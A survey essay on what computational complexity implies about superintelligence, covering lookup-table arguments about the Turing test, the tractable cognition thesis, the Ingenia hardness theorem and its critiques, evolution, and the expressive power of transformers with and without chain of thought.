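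In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson describes trying the soap-film experiment with glass plates, copper rods and between three and seven pegs. With three or four pegs, the film usually but not always formed the shortest network, and it was less reliable with more pegs. Dipping the same pegs again could produce a different network. Some networks contained triangles, which a shortest network never contains, and some missed a peg. Even with four or five pegs, the film could take around ten seconds to settle. The experiment was small and informal, but a few clear failures are enough to refute the claim that films always form the shortest network.

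### Limits on what can be computed at all

The best-known arguments that minds surpass machines are about what machines can prove, not how fast they work. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system of formal rules that is strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that human mathematicians can nevertheless see that such a system is consistent, so no computer that follows fixed rules can match them. Critics reply that the theorem is irrelevant to a computer that may make occasional mistakes, as people do. Mathematicians have also been wrong about consistency, as when Gottlob Frege's system of logic turned out to contain a contradiction.

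Aaronson adds an objection based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a program. Suppose no judge needs to exchange more than 10²⁰ bits to decide. The number of possible conversations is then finite, so a program could pass by using a table that lists a suitable reply at every point in each one. The table would be far too big for the observable universe, but size doesn't matter in computability theory, which covers what computers can do with unlimited time and memory. The theory therefore can't rule out a program that passes.

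Penrose replied that a computer might hold a list of correct answers by chance, without any way to decide which statements are true. Aaronson regards this as a retreat, because Penrose originally claimed that people can do something that machines can't, and his reply is about what happens inside the machine. He suggests that Penrose could instead have made the complexity claim that any program that passes the test must use time, memory or code that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

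If that claim were true, no ordinary computer of realistic size could imitate a person for long. But Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for it and little hope of a proof, since theorists can't yet prove even P ≠ NP. Recent programs also count against it. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, which they had told to play a human character. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. This shows that a program far smaller than an astronomically large table can be convincing for five minutes, though not how the computation needed grows with the length of the conversation.

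In 2012, the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann used computability theory to argue against the possibility of superintelligence, which he defined as any intelligence above the human level. He modelled minds as systems that keep changing as they interact with the world, and concluded that human-level intelligence has an upper bound in a class of problems called Σ₂. One problem in this class is to decide whether a given program runs forever on any input. No computer program can answer this correctly for every program, however long it runs. Wiedermann therefore argued that even exponential growth in computing power could not make machines superintelligent.

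P versus NP has no bearing on Wiedermann's argument. Every problem in NP is computable, because a program can try all the possible proofs, whereas no program could solve the hardest problems in Σ₂ even if P equalled NP. Wiedermann's conclusion is open to the objection that superintelligence only has to exceed what people can actually do. Human intelligence may fall far short of its upper bound, and nobody has shown that people can solve every problem in Σ₂.

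### Lookup tables and understanding

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block used a lookup table to argue that passing the Turing test doesn't prove intelligence. His imaginary machine stores a sensible reply to everything a judge could type in an hour. It would pass a test of that length, but Block wrote that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because it only looks up what its programmers stored. He concluded that intelligence also depends on how a machine produces its replies. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, calls the possibility of memorized answers the best argument against behavioural tests.

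Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, accepted that Block was right in principle and calculated how long a conversation Block's lookup table could sustain. The table needs an entry for everything the judge might type, so each extra bit of information from the judge doubles its size. Shieber estimated that the universe can store at most about 10¹²⁰ bits, and generously raised this to 10²⁰⁰, which is slightly less than 2⁶⁷⁰. English carries about one bit per letter, so a table that filled the universe could handle only about 670 letters from the judge, or less than a minute of speech. The result barely depends on the storage estimate, because squaring the storage only doubles the length of the conversation.

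A smaller table might still pass if the judge happened to type only things it covered. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, proposes repeating the test. Suppose a machine can reply sensibly in no more than half of all possible conversations. The chance that it does so in at least three-quarters of a random sample is, by Shieber's formula, less than 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and less than 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. Real judges don't choose at random from all possible conversations, so these figures are only illustrative. Shieber concludes only that Block's objection fails, and another objection to the test might still succeed.

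McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether the table, if it existed, would be unintelligent. The table would have to store the timing of each reply as well as the words, because a person takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. McDermott imagines an automatic tool that takes a program modeling a human mind and replaces its calculations with stored results until only a table is left. Programmers use milder versions of this technique to speed up software. McDermott argues that anyone who would call the original program intelligent can't simply dismiss the idea that the table is too. Someone who thinks intelligence means working out answers when they are needed would disagree, because the tool did that work in advance.

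In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Levesque uses the size of lookup tables to answer John Searle's Chinese Room. In this 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rule book to write fluent replies to Chinese messages. Searle claims that the man would understand no Chinese even if he memorized the book. Levesque thinks whether the man would understand depends on the book, and replaces Chinese with addition to show why.

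Suppose a man who can't add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A gives the total for every possible list. A man who looks up totals in it isn't adding, but the book would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, so it can't exist. Book B contains a table of single-digit sums and brief instructions for working through the columns and carrying. It is the size of a pamphlet, and Levesque argues that anyone who memorized it would have learned to add, even if they had never heard of addition.

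But using a large table doesn't always mean someone is faking. Levesque also imagines a device that stores the sums of all 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers. A man who used it to work through a list of twenty numbers, with instructions for carrying, would still be adding. If he only had to add two numbers, he would just be looking up answers. For Levesque, the difference is whether the method extends easily to longer lists and larger numbers.

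Levesque concludes that if nobody can fake the addition of twenty numbers, it is absurd to suppose that someone could fake unrestricted conversation in Chinese. His argument is plausible but not a proof, and he admits that for now we can only speculate vaguely about what a real book for Chinese would contain. The computer scientist Ian Parberry had made a related complaint in the 1990s, that Searle imagines a world in which computation requires no resources.

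Aaronson finds replies to Searle that appeal to a program's compactness very interesting, but he is reluctant to say that compactness could make a program conscious. The feasibility of superintelligence doesn't depend on whether it could, because Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance.

### Knowing axioms without knowing theorems

Formal theories of knowledge usually assume that anyone who knows certain facts also knows everything that follows from them. By this standard, anyone who has learned the rules of chess knows whether White can force a win. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

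Aaronson discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591, but few can quickly factor 1,591 into primes, even though both answers contain the same information. Aaronson argues that knowing something often means having a method that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. People know a fast method for multiplying numbers, but not for factoring them.

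Someone who could combine fast methods without limit would still not be omniscient, as a 1965 result by Alan Cobham shows. Cobham started with simple functions such as addition and multiplication. He allowed the output of one efficient function to serve as the input of another, and allowed repetition within limits that stop the numbers from growing too long. The functions built this way are exactly those that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, which excludes perfect play in n × n chess, for example.

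However, one question can belong to both an easy family and a hard one. People usually find it hard to tell whether a large number has factors other than itself and 1, but anyone who notices that 432,150 ends in zero can answer at once. Cobham's rules also can't explain why grandmasters don't know the best first move in standard chess, because it is a single finite problem. Aaronson claims to have solved the problem of logical omniscience only in the limiting case where questions can grow without bound.

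A machine that had read every scientific paper would likewise not know everything that follows from them. It would have to work out the consequences, and some might take too long. But a machine that reasons better than people can learn a lot without any new facts. The proof that VP ≠ VNP follows from axioms that mathematicians have accepted for about a century, but nobody found it until AI systems did in 2026.

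### The tractable cognition thesis

Psychologists often describe a mental ability as a function that turns inputs, such as the light reaching the eye, into outputs, such as a list of the objects in view. *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (van Rooij, 2008) discusses the idea that, because brains have limited resources, people can only have abilities that are feasible to compute. If this is right, a theory that requires an infeasible computation must be wrong, however well it fits small experiments. Marcello Frixione defended a version of the thesis in 2001. The usual version, which van Rooij calls the P-Cognition thesis, equates "feasible" with polynomial time.

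In the philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of coherence, for example, people decide what to believe by making their beliefs fit together. If two claims support each other, a person should accept both or reject both, and if they conflict, a person should accept exactly one. The most coherent set of beliefs satisfies as many of these constraints as possible. When every constraint is a conflict, finding that set is the same problem as Max-Cut, which is NP-hard, so Thagard's problem is NP-hard too. If P ≠ NP, the P-Cognition thesis therefore rules out the theory that people always find the most coherent set of beliefs.

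Van Rooij objects that the P-Cognition thesis may be too strict and could make psychologists reject true theories. The inputs people encounter may have features that keep the problem easy. Suppose a juror has hundreds of beliefs about a case but only five pairs of them conflict. Those pairs contain at most ten beliefs, so there are at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to accept or reject them. Once those beliefs are settled, only supporting pairs remain, and a standard polynomial-time algorithm can find the best choice for the other beliefs.

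With k conflicts, this method takes a number of steps that is at most 4ᵏ times a polynomial in the number of beliefs. Theorists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in f(k) × nᶜ steps, where n is the input's length, k is some other feature of the input, and c is a constant. The number of steps can grow exponentially with k, but only polynomially with n. Searching for a clique by trying every group of k people doesn't qualify, because it takes about nᵏ steps and the power of n rises with k.

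Van Rooij proposes replacing the P-Cognition thesis with the FPT-Cognition thesis, which requires human abilities to be fixed-parameter tractable for features that are small in practice. The new thesis is more realistic but harder to test, because a psychologist could rescue a theory by choosing a convenient feature afterwards, and the definition doesn't specify how small the feature must be. *A Note On Tractability and AI* accepts that equating fixed-parameter tractable with "efficiently solvable" requires judgement.

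The thesis can still make predictions. For example, if the juror used the method above, extra conflicts should cause far more trouble than extra beliefs. *Tractability and the computational mind* reviews experiments on categorization, language and social reasoning, and finds several cases where the P-Cognition thesis fails but the fixed-parameter version survives. In one kind of social reasoning, however, the tasks people found harder were not the ones that were harder to compute.

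People may only approximate the most coherent set of beliefs, as psychologists could also say. But if they use a rule of thumb that often misses the most coherent set, they are computing a different function, and a theory of what people do should describe that function instead.

*Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025) draws a more radical conclusion from intractability, that the mind is not a machine. But if a model of some ability requires an infeasible computation and people clearly have the ability, the most likely explanation is that the model is wrong. Van Rooij and several colleagues have since argued that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable, which is a claim about building minds, not running them.

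*A Note On Tractability and AI* extends the thesis to computers, since their resources are also limited. More powerful hardware would then help much more with some parts of a task than with others. A machine that used the juror's method and was a million times faster could handle only about ten more conflicts in the same time, but about a million times as many beliefs if the rest of the work grows in proportion to their number. Unless it found a better algorithm, its main advantage over people on such a task would be the number of beliefs it could consider, not the number of conflicts it could resolve perfectly.

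## Whether learning intelligence from data is intractable

A program that takes little computation to run can take a great deal to find. Decrypting a message takes milliseconds with the key to a good cipher, but searching for the key could take longer than the universe has existed. Human brains run on about 20 watts, but we can't infer from this how much computation it would take to find a program with human-level intelligence.

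Engineers mostly look for such programs by machine learning. They choose a general form for the program, then use an algorithm to adjust millions or billions of numbers in it until its output fits a large set of examples. Since the 1980s theorists have proved that several versions of this task are intractable, and in 2024 a group of researchers argued that learning human-like intelligence is intractable too.

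### Training a network of three nodes

A neural network consists of nodes, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds up the results. In the oldest kind of network, a node outputs 1 if the sum exceeds some threshold and 0 otherwise. Training means finding weights and thresholds that make the network's output match the examples. For a single node, standard methods find a perfect match in polynomial time whenever one exists.

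*Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (Blum and Rivest, 1988) proves that three nodes are enough to make training hard. In a network where two nodes read the same n inputs and a third combines their outputs, deciding whether any weights and thresholds fit a given set of examples is NP-complete. A later paper, *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* (Abrahamsen et al.), proves that for networks in general, deciding whether the total error can fall below a given level is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Most theorists expect that problem to lie outside NP.

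Both theorems fix the network in advance, and a different network can make the same examples easy to learn. For example, no single threshold node can compute whether exactly one of two inputs, x and y, is 1. But if the node also receives the product xy as an input, it can do so with weights 1, 1 and −2 and a threshold of ½. Theorists call learning "proper" if the learner's answer must have the same form as the rule behind the data. Learning is often much easier when it is "improper", meaning that the answer can be any efficient program.

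### Learning and cryptography

Improper learning can still be hard. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved in 1989 that anyone who could learn certain simple classes of rules from examples could break RSA, a widely used cipher. These classes include networks with a few layers of threshold nodes.

In a public-key cipher like RSA, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. An attacker can therefore encrypt a million random messages to get a million encrypted texts with known decryptions. A small program that decrypts them all exists, because the key's owner uses it. If a learning algorithm could find that program or any other that does the same job from these examples, the cipher would be useless.

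This argument assumes that the cipher is secure for typical keys, which would not follow from P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP would make improper learning hard. *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) describes a major obstacle that Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao found in 2008. They showed that a common type of reduction cannot prove improper learning NP-hard unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

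Average-case hardness matters more than worst-case hardness. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) proved that if NP is easy on average, an efficient form of inductive inference (predicting what comes next from what came before) is feasible. It is less clear what follows if NP is hard on average. Even then, there might be no one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs, and which most cryptography needs. Hirahara and Nanashima (2026) linked this question to the problem of estimating the length of the shortest program that fits imperfect data. Closing a small gap between two approximation factors for that learning problem would show that one-way functions exist if NP is hard on average.

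### Why gradient descent works anyway

Engineers train networks by gradient descent. The algorithm calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times. The output of a threshold node jumps from 0 to 1, which gives the algorithm no slope to follow. This is one reason modern networks use smoother functions.

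Gradient descent can succeed without contradicting the hardness theorems, because it doesn't have to find the best weights or work on every set of examples. Engineers also use networks much larger than the task seems to require. In 2014 Roi Livni, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Ohad Shamir generated examples with a small network and tried to train other networks to match it. Networks of the same size tended to get stuck, but networks several times larger succeeded. Theorists later proved that gradient descent can fit almost any set of examples nearly perfectly if the network is wide enough.

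A network can fit its training examples without learning anything that applies to new ones. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and four colleagues showed that ordinary image-recognition networks could fit randomly labeled photographs, even though no pattern linked the photographs to their labels. To do well on new examples, a network also needs a design and training method that suit the data.

Gradient descent can do badly when a partly correct guess is no more accurate than a random one, as in learning parity. Suppose each example is a string of 100 bits, labeled by whether the number of 1s in 50 secret positions is odd or even. A guess with 49 of the positions right and one missing gives the correct label for exactly half of all strings, which is no better than tossing a coin. Gradient descent relies on partial progress, so it gets almost no information about how to improve its guess. Gaussian elimination,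 by contrast, finds the positions from slightly more than 100 random examples.

Data with intermediate steps are much easier to learn from. Suppose the label depends partly on one bit, partly on the parity of that bit and a second, and partly on the parity of those two and a third. A network can then learn the first bit and add the others one at a time. Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz proved in 2022 that some two-layer networks need intermediate steps like these to learn quickly.

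The 2025 paper by Hirahara and Nanashima gives a more general criterion, based on compression, for which sources of data an efficient algorithm can learn to predict. The criterion doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. A program can compress a text by predicting each symbol from the earlier ones and using fewer bits for the symbols it predicts well. Human writing compresses well this way. In 2023 DeepMind researchers used a language model to shrink a gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 8% of its size, not counting the model, while the common program gzip reached about 32%. The criterion doesn't explain why gradient descent finds such good predictors, and no theory fully explains it.

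### The AI-by-Learning theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious hardness claim. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they say they have proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable".

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect error-free examples, each pairing a situation, written as a string of n bits, with something a human might do in it. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Ingenia's computer has room for a program of at most K bits.

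The AI-by-Learning problem is to find a program within this limit that behaves like a human slightly more often than chance. Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like in any given situation. A program that chooses at random is then right 1% of the time. Ingenia's program must beat this by a margin that can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/n raised to some fixed power. If n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², being right 1.01% of the time is enough. Ingenia's method can also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success shrinks no faster than 1/n raised to some fixed power.

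The Ingenia Theorem states that no method solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. It assumes that randomized algorithms with a small chance of error can't solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. This assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, but most theorists believe it.

The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which each example is a string of n bits with a label of 0 or 1. Either some efficient program of at most k bits always gives the right label, or no program of at most k bits does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to decide which is true. Hirahara proved in 2022 that this task is NP-hard, although Ker-I Ko had shown three decades earlier that no argument that works with every oracle could prove a result of this kind.

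The reduction has four steps:

1. Suppose that some method solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any source of examples for Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as human behaviour, and set K equal to k.
3. Run the method many times and test each resulting program on new examples.
4. If the best program clearly beats coin-tossing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

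If a perfect program exists, the method will probably produce at least one program that beats chance. If none exists, no program within the size limit can beat chance, so none will pass the test except by luck. The method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly, which contradicts the assumption.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built within the next few decades is extremely unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call such systems "decoys", which can seem human in casual tests but go wrong in exponentially many situations. They say the same about systems built to have a single human ability, such as language or reasoning. They argue that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because a fast way to make and join the pieces would be a fast way to make the whole.

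### Human behaviour and arbitrary data

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy rejects the second step of the reduction. He points out that the supposed method only has to learn human behaviour, but the proof runs it on data from any source a computer can sample efficiently. A method that predicts people well might fail on artificial strings, and then it would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

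The reduction works if the method must succeed on every such source. But the theorem then shows only that some rules are easy to compute and hard to learn, which theorists have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy points out that "human behaviour" could be replaced throughout the proof by "the correct labels for ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, without changing the mathematics. If the proof were sound, it would therefore also rule out learning to classify these photographs, which a neural network learned to do well in 2012. The same kind of substitution would "prove" that no program can learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

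Van Rooij and colleagues argue that Ingenia's ideal conditions make the problem easier than the real one, so its difficulty is a lower bound on the real problem's difficulty. Perfect data and a low standard do make it easier. But allowing arbitrary data may make it harder, because human behaviour is highly structured. People playing chess, for example, follow the rules and usually try to win.

Repairing the proof would require translating hard problems into data that people could plausibly have produced, which in turn would require a mathematical definition of human behaviour that nobody has. One could try to avoid this by arguing that some human behaviour must be unlearnable, because people with pen and paper can carry out almost any algorithm, including encryption. Guerzhoy replies that the problem may become easy if the data include people's written working. If the data leave out a secret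 key, prediction may be impossible, but that is no more interesting than failing to guess a password.

A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some rules over others. Convolutional networks, which succeeded on ImageNet, apply the same pattern detectors to every part of an image, so they don't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner. No bias suits every possible problem, but a suitable one could make human behaviour learnable. Guerzhoy acknowledges not having shown that such a bias exists for human behaviour as a whole.

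Hirahara's construction also gives hard cases only if the size limit K is less than roughly n, the number of bits in the description of a single situation. When a perfect program exists in the construction, it computes the parity of certain positions, as in the earlier example. Gaussian elimination easily finds a set of positions that fits, and a list of them takes about n bits. The hard part is deciding whether a much shorter program would also fit, perhaps because the positions follow a pattern such as "every third one". For a situation described in a page of text, K would have to be less than about 3 kilobytes, whereas large AI models take up many gigabytes. A hardness result for programs as large as those models would need a different basis, such as the cryptographic assumptions.

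According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has stressed that the theorem covers only data that a computer can sample efficiently. This is true, but such data can still look nothing like human behaviour. In 2026 van Rooij and Guest repeated the original conclusion in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, which says the sun will die out before machine learning produces human-level AI. The article's main text doesn't address the objection about arbitrary data.

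The theorem's very low standard also makes its conclusion about people hard to believe. Maia, a chess program trained on amateurs' games, correctly predicts about half of their moves, although a typical position offers around 30 legal ones. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that simple situations may be learnable but argue that performance can't scale up to complex ones. That claim needs a proof that applies to human data, which the theorem doesn't provide. They have a stronger case when they deny that human-level AI is inevitable, since nobody has proved that machine learning must produce it. Guerzhoy agrees that it isn't inevitable.

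Even a sound proof that learning to imitate people is intractable would not rule out other routes to superintelligence, because a superintelligence has to perform well but doesn't have to behave like a human. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, by playing against itself, and won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make a different impossibility argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They hold that human intelligence arises from complex systems whose behaviour no model we can build will ever capture. This argument would apply even if P equalled NP. They dismiss high benchmark scores partly because test questions leak into training data. Leakage is a reasonable complaint about many benchmarks, but it can't explain the proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November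 2026, since there was no earlier proof for their models to copy.

### What evolution found

Children learn to behave like humans from a feasible amount of experience, so at least one learning mechanism with a suitable inductive bias exists. The human genome, which guides the construction of the brain, has about 3 billion letters, which would fit in 750 megabytes. The inductive bias people are born with may therefore be fairly compact, but finding it could still have taken an enormous search.

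Evolution found human intelligence through a search without foresight. Mutations happened whether or not they helped, and natural selection kept the ones whose carriers left more descendants. Engineers can plan, measure and copy what works, so their search might take much less effort.

Learning intelligence from data would have to be much more efficient than evolution, because repeating evolution's search would take an impractical amount of computation. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that simulating the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary history would take about 10⁴¹ operations. A computer that performed 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about 3 million billion years. However, gradient descent gets much more information from each trial than evolution does, because it calculates a useful direction of change for every weight at once, while natural selection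 depends mostly on which animals survived and reproduced.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, uses evolution to argue against the view that no physical process can tractably produce human-level language. Evolution is a physical process, and it produced human beings. If producing human-level language is intractable assuming P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds it more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe that something so unlikely happened.

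Evolution's success is not much evidence that P = NP. Evolution produced human brains once, at one size, which doesn't show how the computation needed for a search grows with the size of the problem. The simpler explanation is that finding a human-level mind was never intractable in the relevant sense.

*LessWrong* readers have debated a similar inference about proteins. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* objects to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's use of evolution as evidence that protein folding is tractable. Evolution shows only that the proteins it happened to find can fold, not that folding is easy for some well-defined class. This is a fair objection to general claims about folding, but it applies less to intelligence, because engineers need to find only one program with human-level intelligence, not a method that would find every such program.

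The objection that evolution may have produced human intelligence by luck is harder to dismiss, because if it had failed, no one would be here to ask the question. In 2012, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom suggested looking at abilities that evolved more than once. Octopuses can solve puzzles and crows can make tools, yet our last common ancestor with octopuses was probably a simple worm-like animal that lived more than 500 million years ago. Humans could have existed without clever octopuses or crows, so any luck needed for our own existence doesn't explain their intelligence. These animals are evidence that evolution can produce a fair amount of intelligence without extraordinary luck, but they are much weaker evidence about the last step to human-level intelligence, which as far as we know happened in only one lineage.

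## What complexity theory implies about language models

Complexity theory also limits what a trained program can compute. A large language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, neural networks with a fixed number of layers. To choose each new token, the model passes the text so far through those layers once. A harder question doesn't get more layers, so some researchers have argued that language models cannot carry out, or even check, tasks that need a lot of computation.

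### A fixed budget for each token

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) gives the best-known version of this argument. Each layer of a transformer uses attention, which compares every token with every other. For N tokens, each represented by d numbers, this takes about N² × d operations. The count depends on the length of the text, not its difficulty. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, runs 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt, whether the prompt is a question about renewable energy or an algebra puzzle.

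According to Sikka and Sikka's theorem, a language model "will unavoidably hallucinate" if its prompt of N tokens contains a task of size n, where n is less than N, that takes n³ steps or more. They count a right answer reached by luck as a hallucination. Their proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem, by which computers can solve more problems if they have sufficiently more time. Their examples of such tasks include multiplying two n × n tables, listing every string of k tokens, and checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest.

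Sikka and Sikka's examples don't support their theorem well. Two 10 × 10 tables contain 200 numbers, so the prompt has at least 200 tokens (N). Llama-3.2-3B uses 3,072 numbers per token (d), so N² × d is about 123 million, but multiplying the tables takes only 1,000 multiplications. Larger tables widen the gap, because for n × n tables N² grows at least as fast as n⁴, while the number of multiplications grows as n³. Checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest takes about 6 × 10¹⁶ comparisons only because Sikka and Sikka rule out any faster method than comparing all the routes. A method from 1962 finds the shortest route in about 400 million steps. Listing every string of a given length does take exponential time, but the answer is exponentially long, so no computer or person could do it quickly.

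A more serious problem is that N² × d measures the computation in a single pass, and a model makes a new pass for every token it writes. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens of working before they answer. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this helps, because each token still comes from the same limited operation and the token budget is too small for many complex tasks. They are right that budgets can be too small, but repeating a limited operation can achieve far more than doing it once. Computer chips, for example, run complex programs by repeating simple operations.

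The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argues that a language model must be adapting plans from its training data rather than searching for them, because it takes about as long to produce a token for a hard planning problem as for an easy one. His group tested models on stacking blocks in a given order. In 2023, GPT-4 solved about a third of the problems, and almost none when the researchers replaced words like "stack" with unrelated ones. In 2024, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview solved 98% of the original problems and 53% of the reworded ones, but only 24% of a set of problems that needed at least 20 steps.

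P ≠ NP can't explain these failures, because any valid plan counted as correct and one is easy to find. Putting every block on the table and then building each tower from the bottom always works.

### What one pass can compute

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. This class contains the yes-or-no problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates, where each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote.

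The proofs turn the transformer into such a circuit. The hardest step is attention, which averages numbers from all n tokens. Majority gates can compute this average in a fixed number of layers. A transformer with 100 layers therefore becomes a circuit whose number of layers does not depend on the input's length.

TC⁰ is a small class, but it includes multiplying, dividing and sorting numbers. It probably doesn't include following a ball under one of five cups through a long list of swaps. The obvious method updates the ball's position after each swap, so the number of successive steps grows with the list, but the number of layers stays fixed.

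The theorem depends on two assumptions:

- **Precision.** The transformer stores each number with about log n bits, which is enough to count the tokens. If the number of bits stays constant as n grows, the transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. With unlimited precision it could do much more, but no real machine has that.
- **Uniformity.** One simple procedure must generate the circuits for all input lengths. Otherwise a designer could build a different answer into the circuit for each length, including answers that no program could compute.

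Nobody has proved that TC⁰ differs from P, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note. The claim that one pass can't track the cups is therefore a conjecture, though widely believed. It is also about what happens as the number of swaps grows, so it doesn't determine how many swaps a particular model can follow.

Adding blank tokens to the input gives a transformer more room to compute but doesn't remove the limit. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that with polynomially many blank tokens, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that this result barely depends on the type of attention, the width of the model or the exact uniformity rule, as long as precision grows with the input. To solve problems outside TC⁰, the transformer has to repeat some of its layers more times for longer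 inputs or write down intermediate results.

### Writing out the steps

A model that writes out its working, or "chain of thought", can read each result before producing the next. To track a ball hidden under one of several shuffled cups, for example, it could write the ball's position after every swap. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved that transformers with polynomially many such steps can solve exactly the problems in P.

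One half of the proof shows that a transformer can imitate any ordinary computer, modelled as a machine that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each token records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To work out the next step, the transformer does the following:

1. It adds up all the earlier moves to find where the machine is on the tape.
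2. It uses attention to find the last time the machine was at that position.
3. It reads the symbol that the machine wrote there.

The other half is simpler. An ordinary computer can run the transformer for t steps on an input of length n in roughly t² + n² operations, so polynomially many steps take polynomial time.

The proof assumes a slightly idealized transformer. Its precision grows with the logarithm of the total number of tokens, it divides its attention equally among the highest-scoring tokens, and it can apply a standard rescaling operation to selected parts of its data. If designers can use a different transformer for each input length, polynomially many steps are enough to solve every problem in P/poly, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve without the uniformity rule. Most theorists believe that P/poly doesn't contain the NP-complete problems either.

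Allowing more chain-of-thought steps provably makes more problems solvable. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) showed that some problems can be solved in about n^1.01 steps but not in any fixed multiple of n. The same is true for larger step budgets and for any fixed increase in the exponent, however small. Unlike the claim about the cups, this result doesn't rely on an unproved conjecture. It doesn't establish which everyday problems need the extra steps.

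*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) studies how many tokens models need to solve three easy problems, one of which is deciding whether a string of n bits contains more 1s than 0s. It assumes that only a small, fixed amount of information can flow into each new token, and proves that the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to n. In experiments, GPT-5.2's token use grew roughly in proportion to n, and models performed worse when their token limit was too low. But a transformer with the precision assumed in the TC⁰ theorem could count the bits in a single pass. Theorems about transformers can therefore have opposite implications for the same simple task, depending on how much information each token is assumed to carry.

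Tomlinson and colleagues also point out that a transformer can't solve an NP-hard problem with polynomially many chain-of-thought tokens unless P equals NP. If it could, a computer running the transformer would solve the problem in polynomial time.

A language model that can write out its reasoning faces the same limit as every other computer on what it can solve in polynomial time. Tools and repeated attempts don't change this, provided the tools are ordinary programs and everything together takes polynomial time. Repeated attempts can still be very useful. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a valid timetable and a program can check the result, at least one of 300 independent attempts will succeed about 95% of the time. On the hardest instances, though, the chance might be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, and no realistic number of attempts would be enough. Because models choose tokens partly at random, ruling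 out a fast method of this kind requires the slightly stronger assumption about randomized algorithms that the Ingenia Theorem also uses.

### Systems that call other programs

Suppose the college registrar asks a language model for an exam timetable. The model writes a short program that translates the clashes into a logical formula, and passes the formula to a SAT solver. The solver may run for an hour, and the number of operations the model spends on each token does not limit what the solver can do in that time. Sikka and Sikka's theorem covers "an LLM-based agent", but they acknowledge that their work is about individual models and that several working together can achieve more.

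They also argue that one agent can't reliably check another's work, because checking is often harder than the task itself. But "yes" answers to problems in NP are an exception. A proof checker such as Lean goes through a formal proof line by line, so it rejects a model's bad proofs no matter how many the model produces. Kambhampati similarly recommends having a language model propose plans and separate programs test them.

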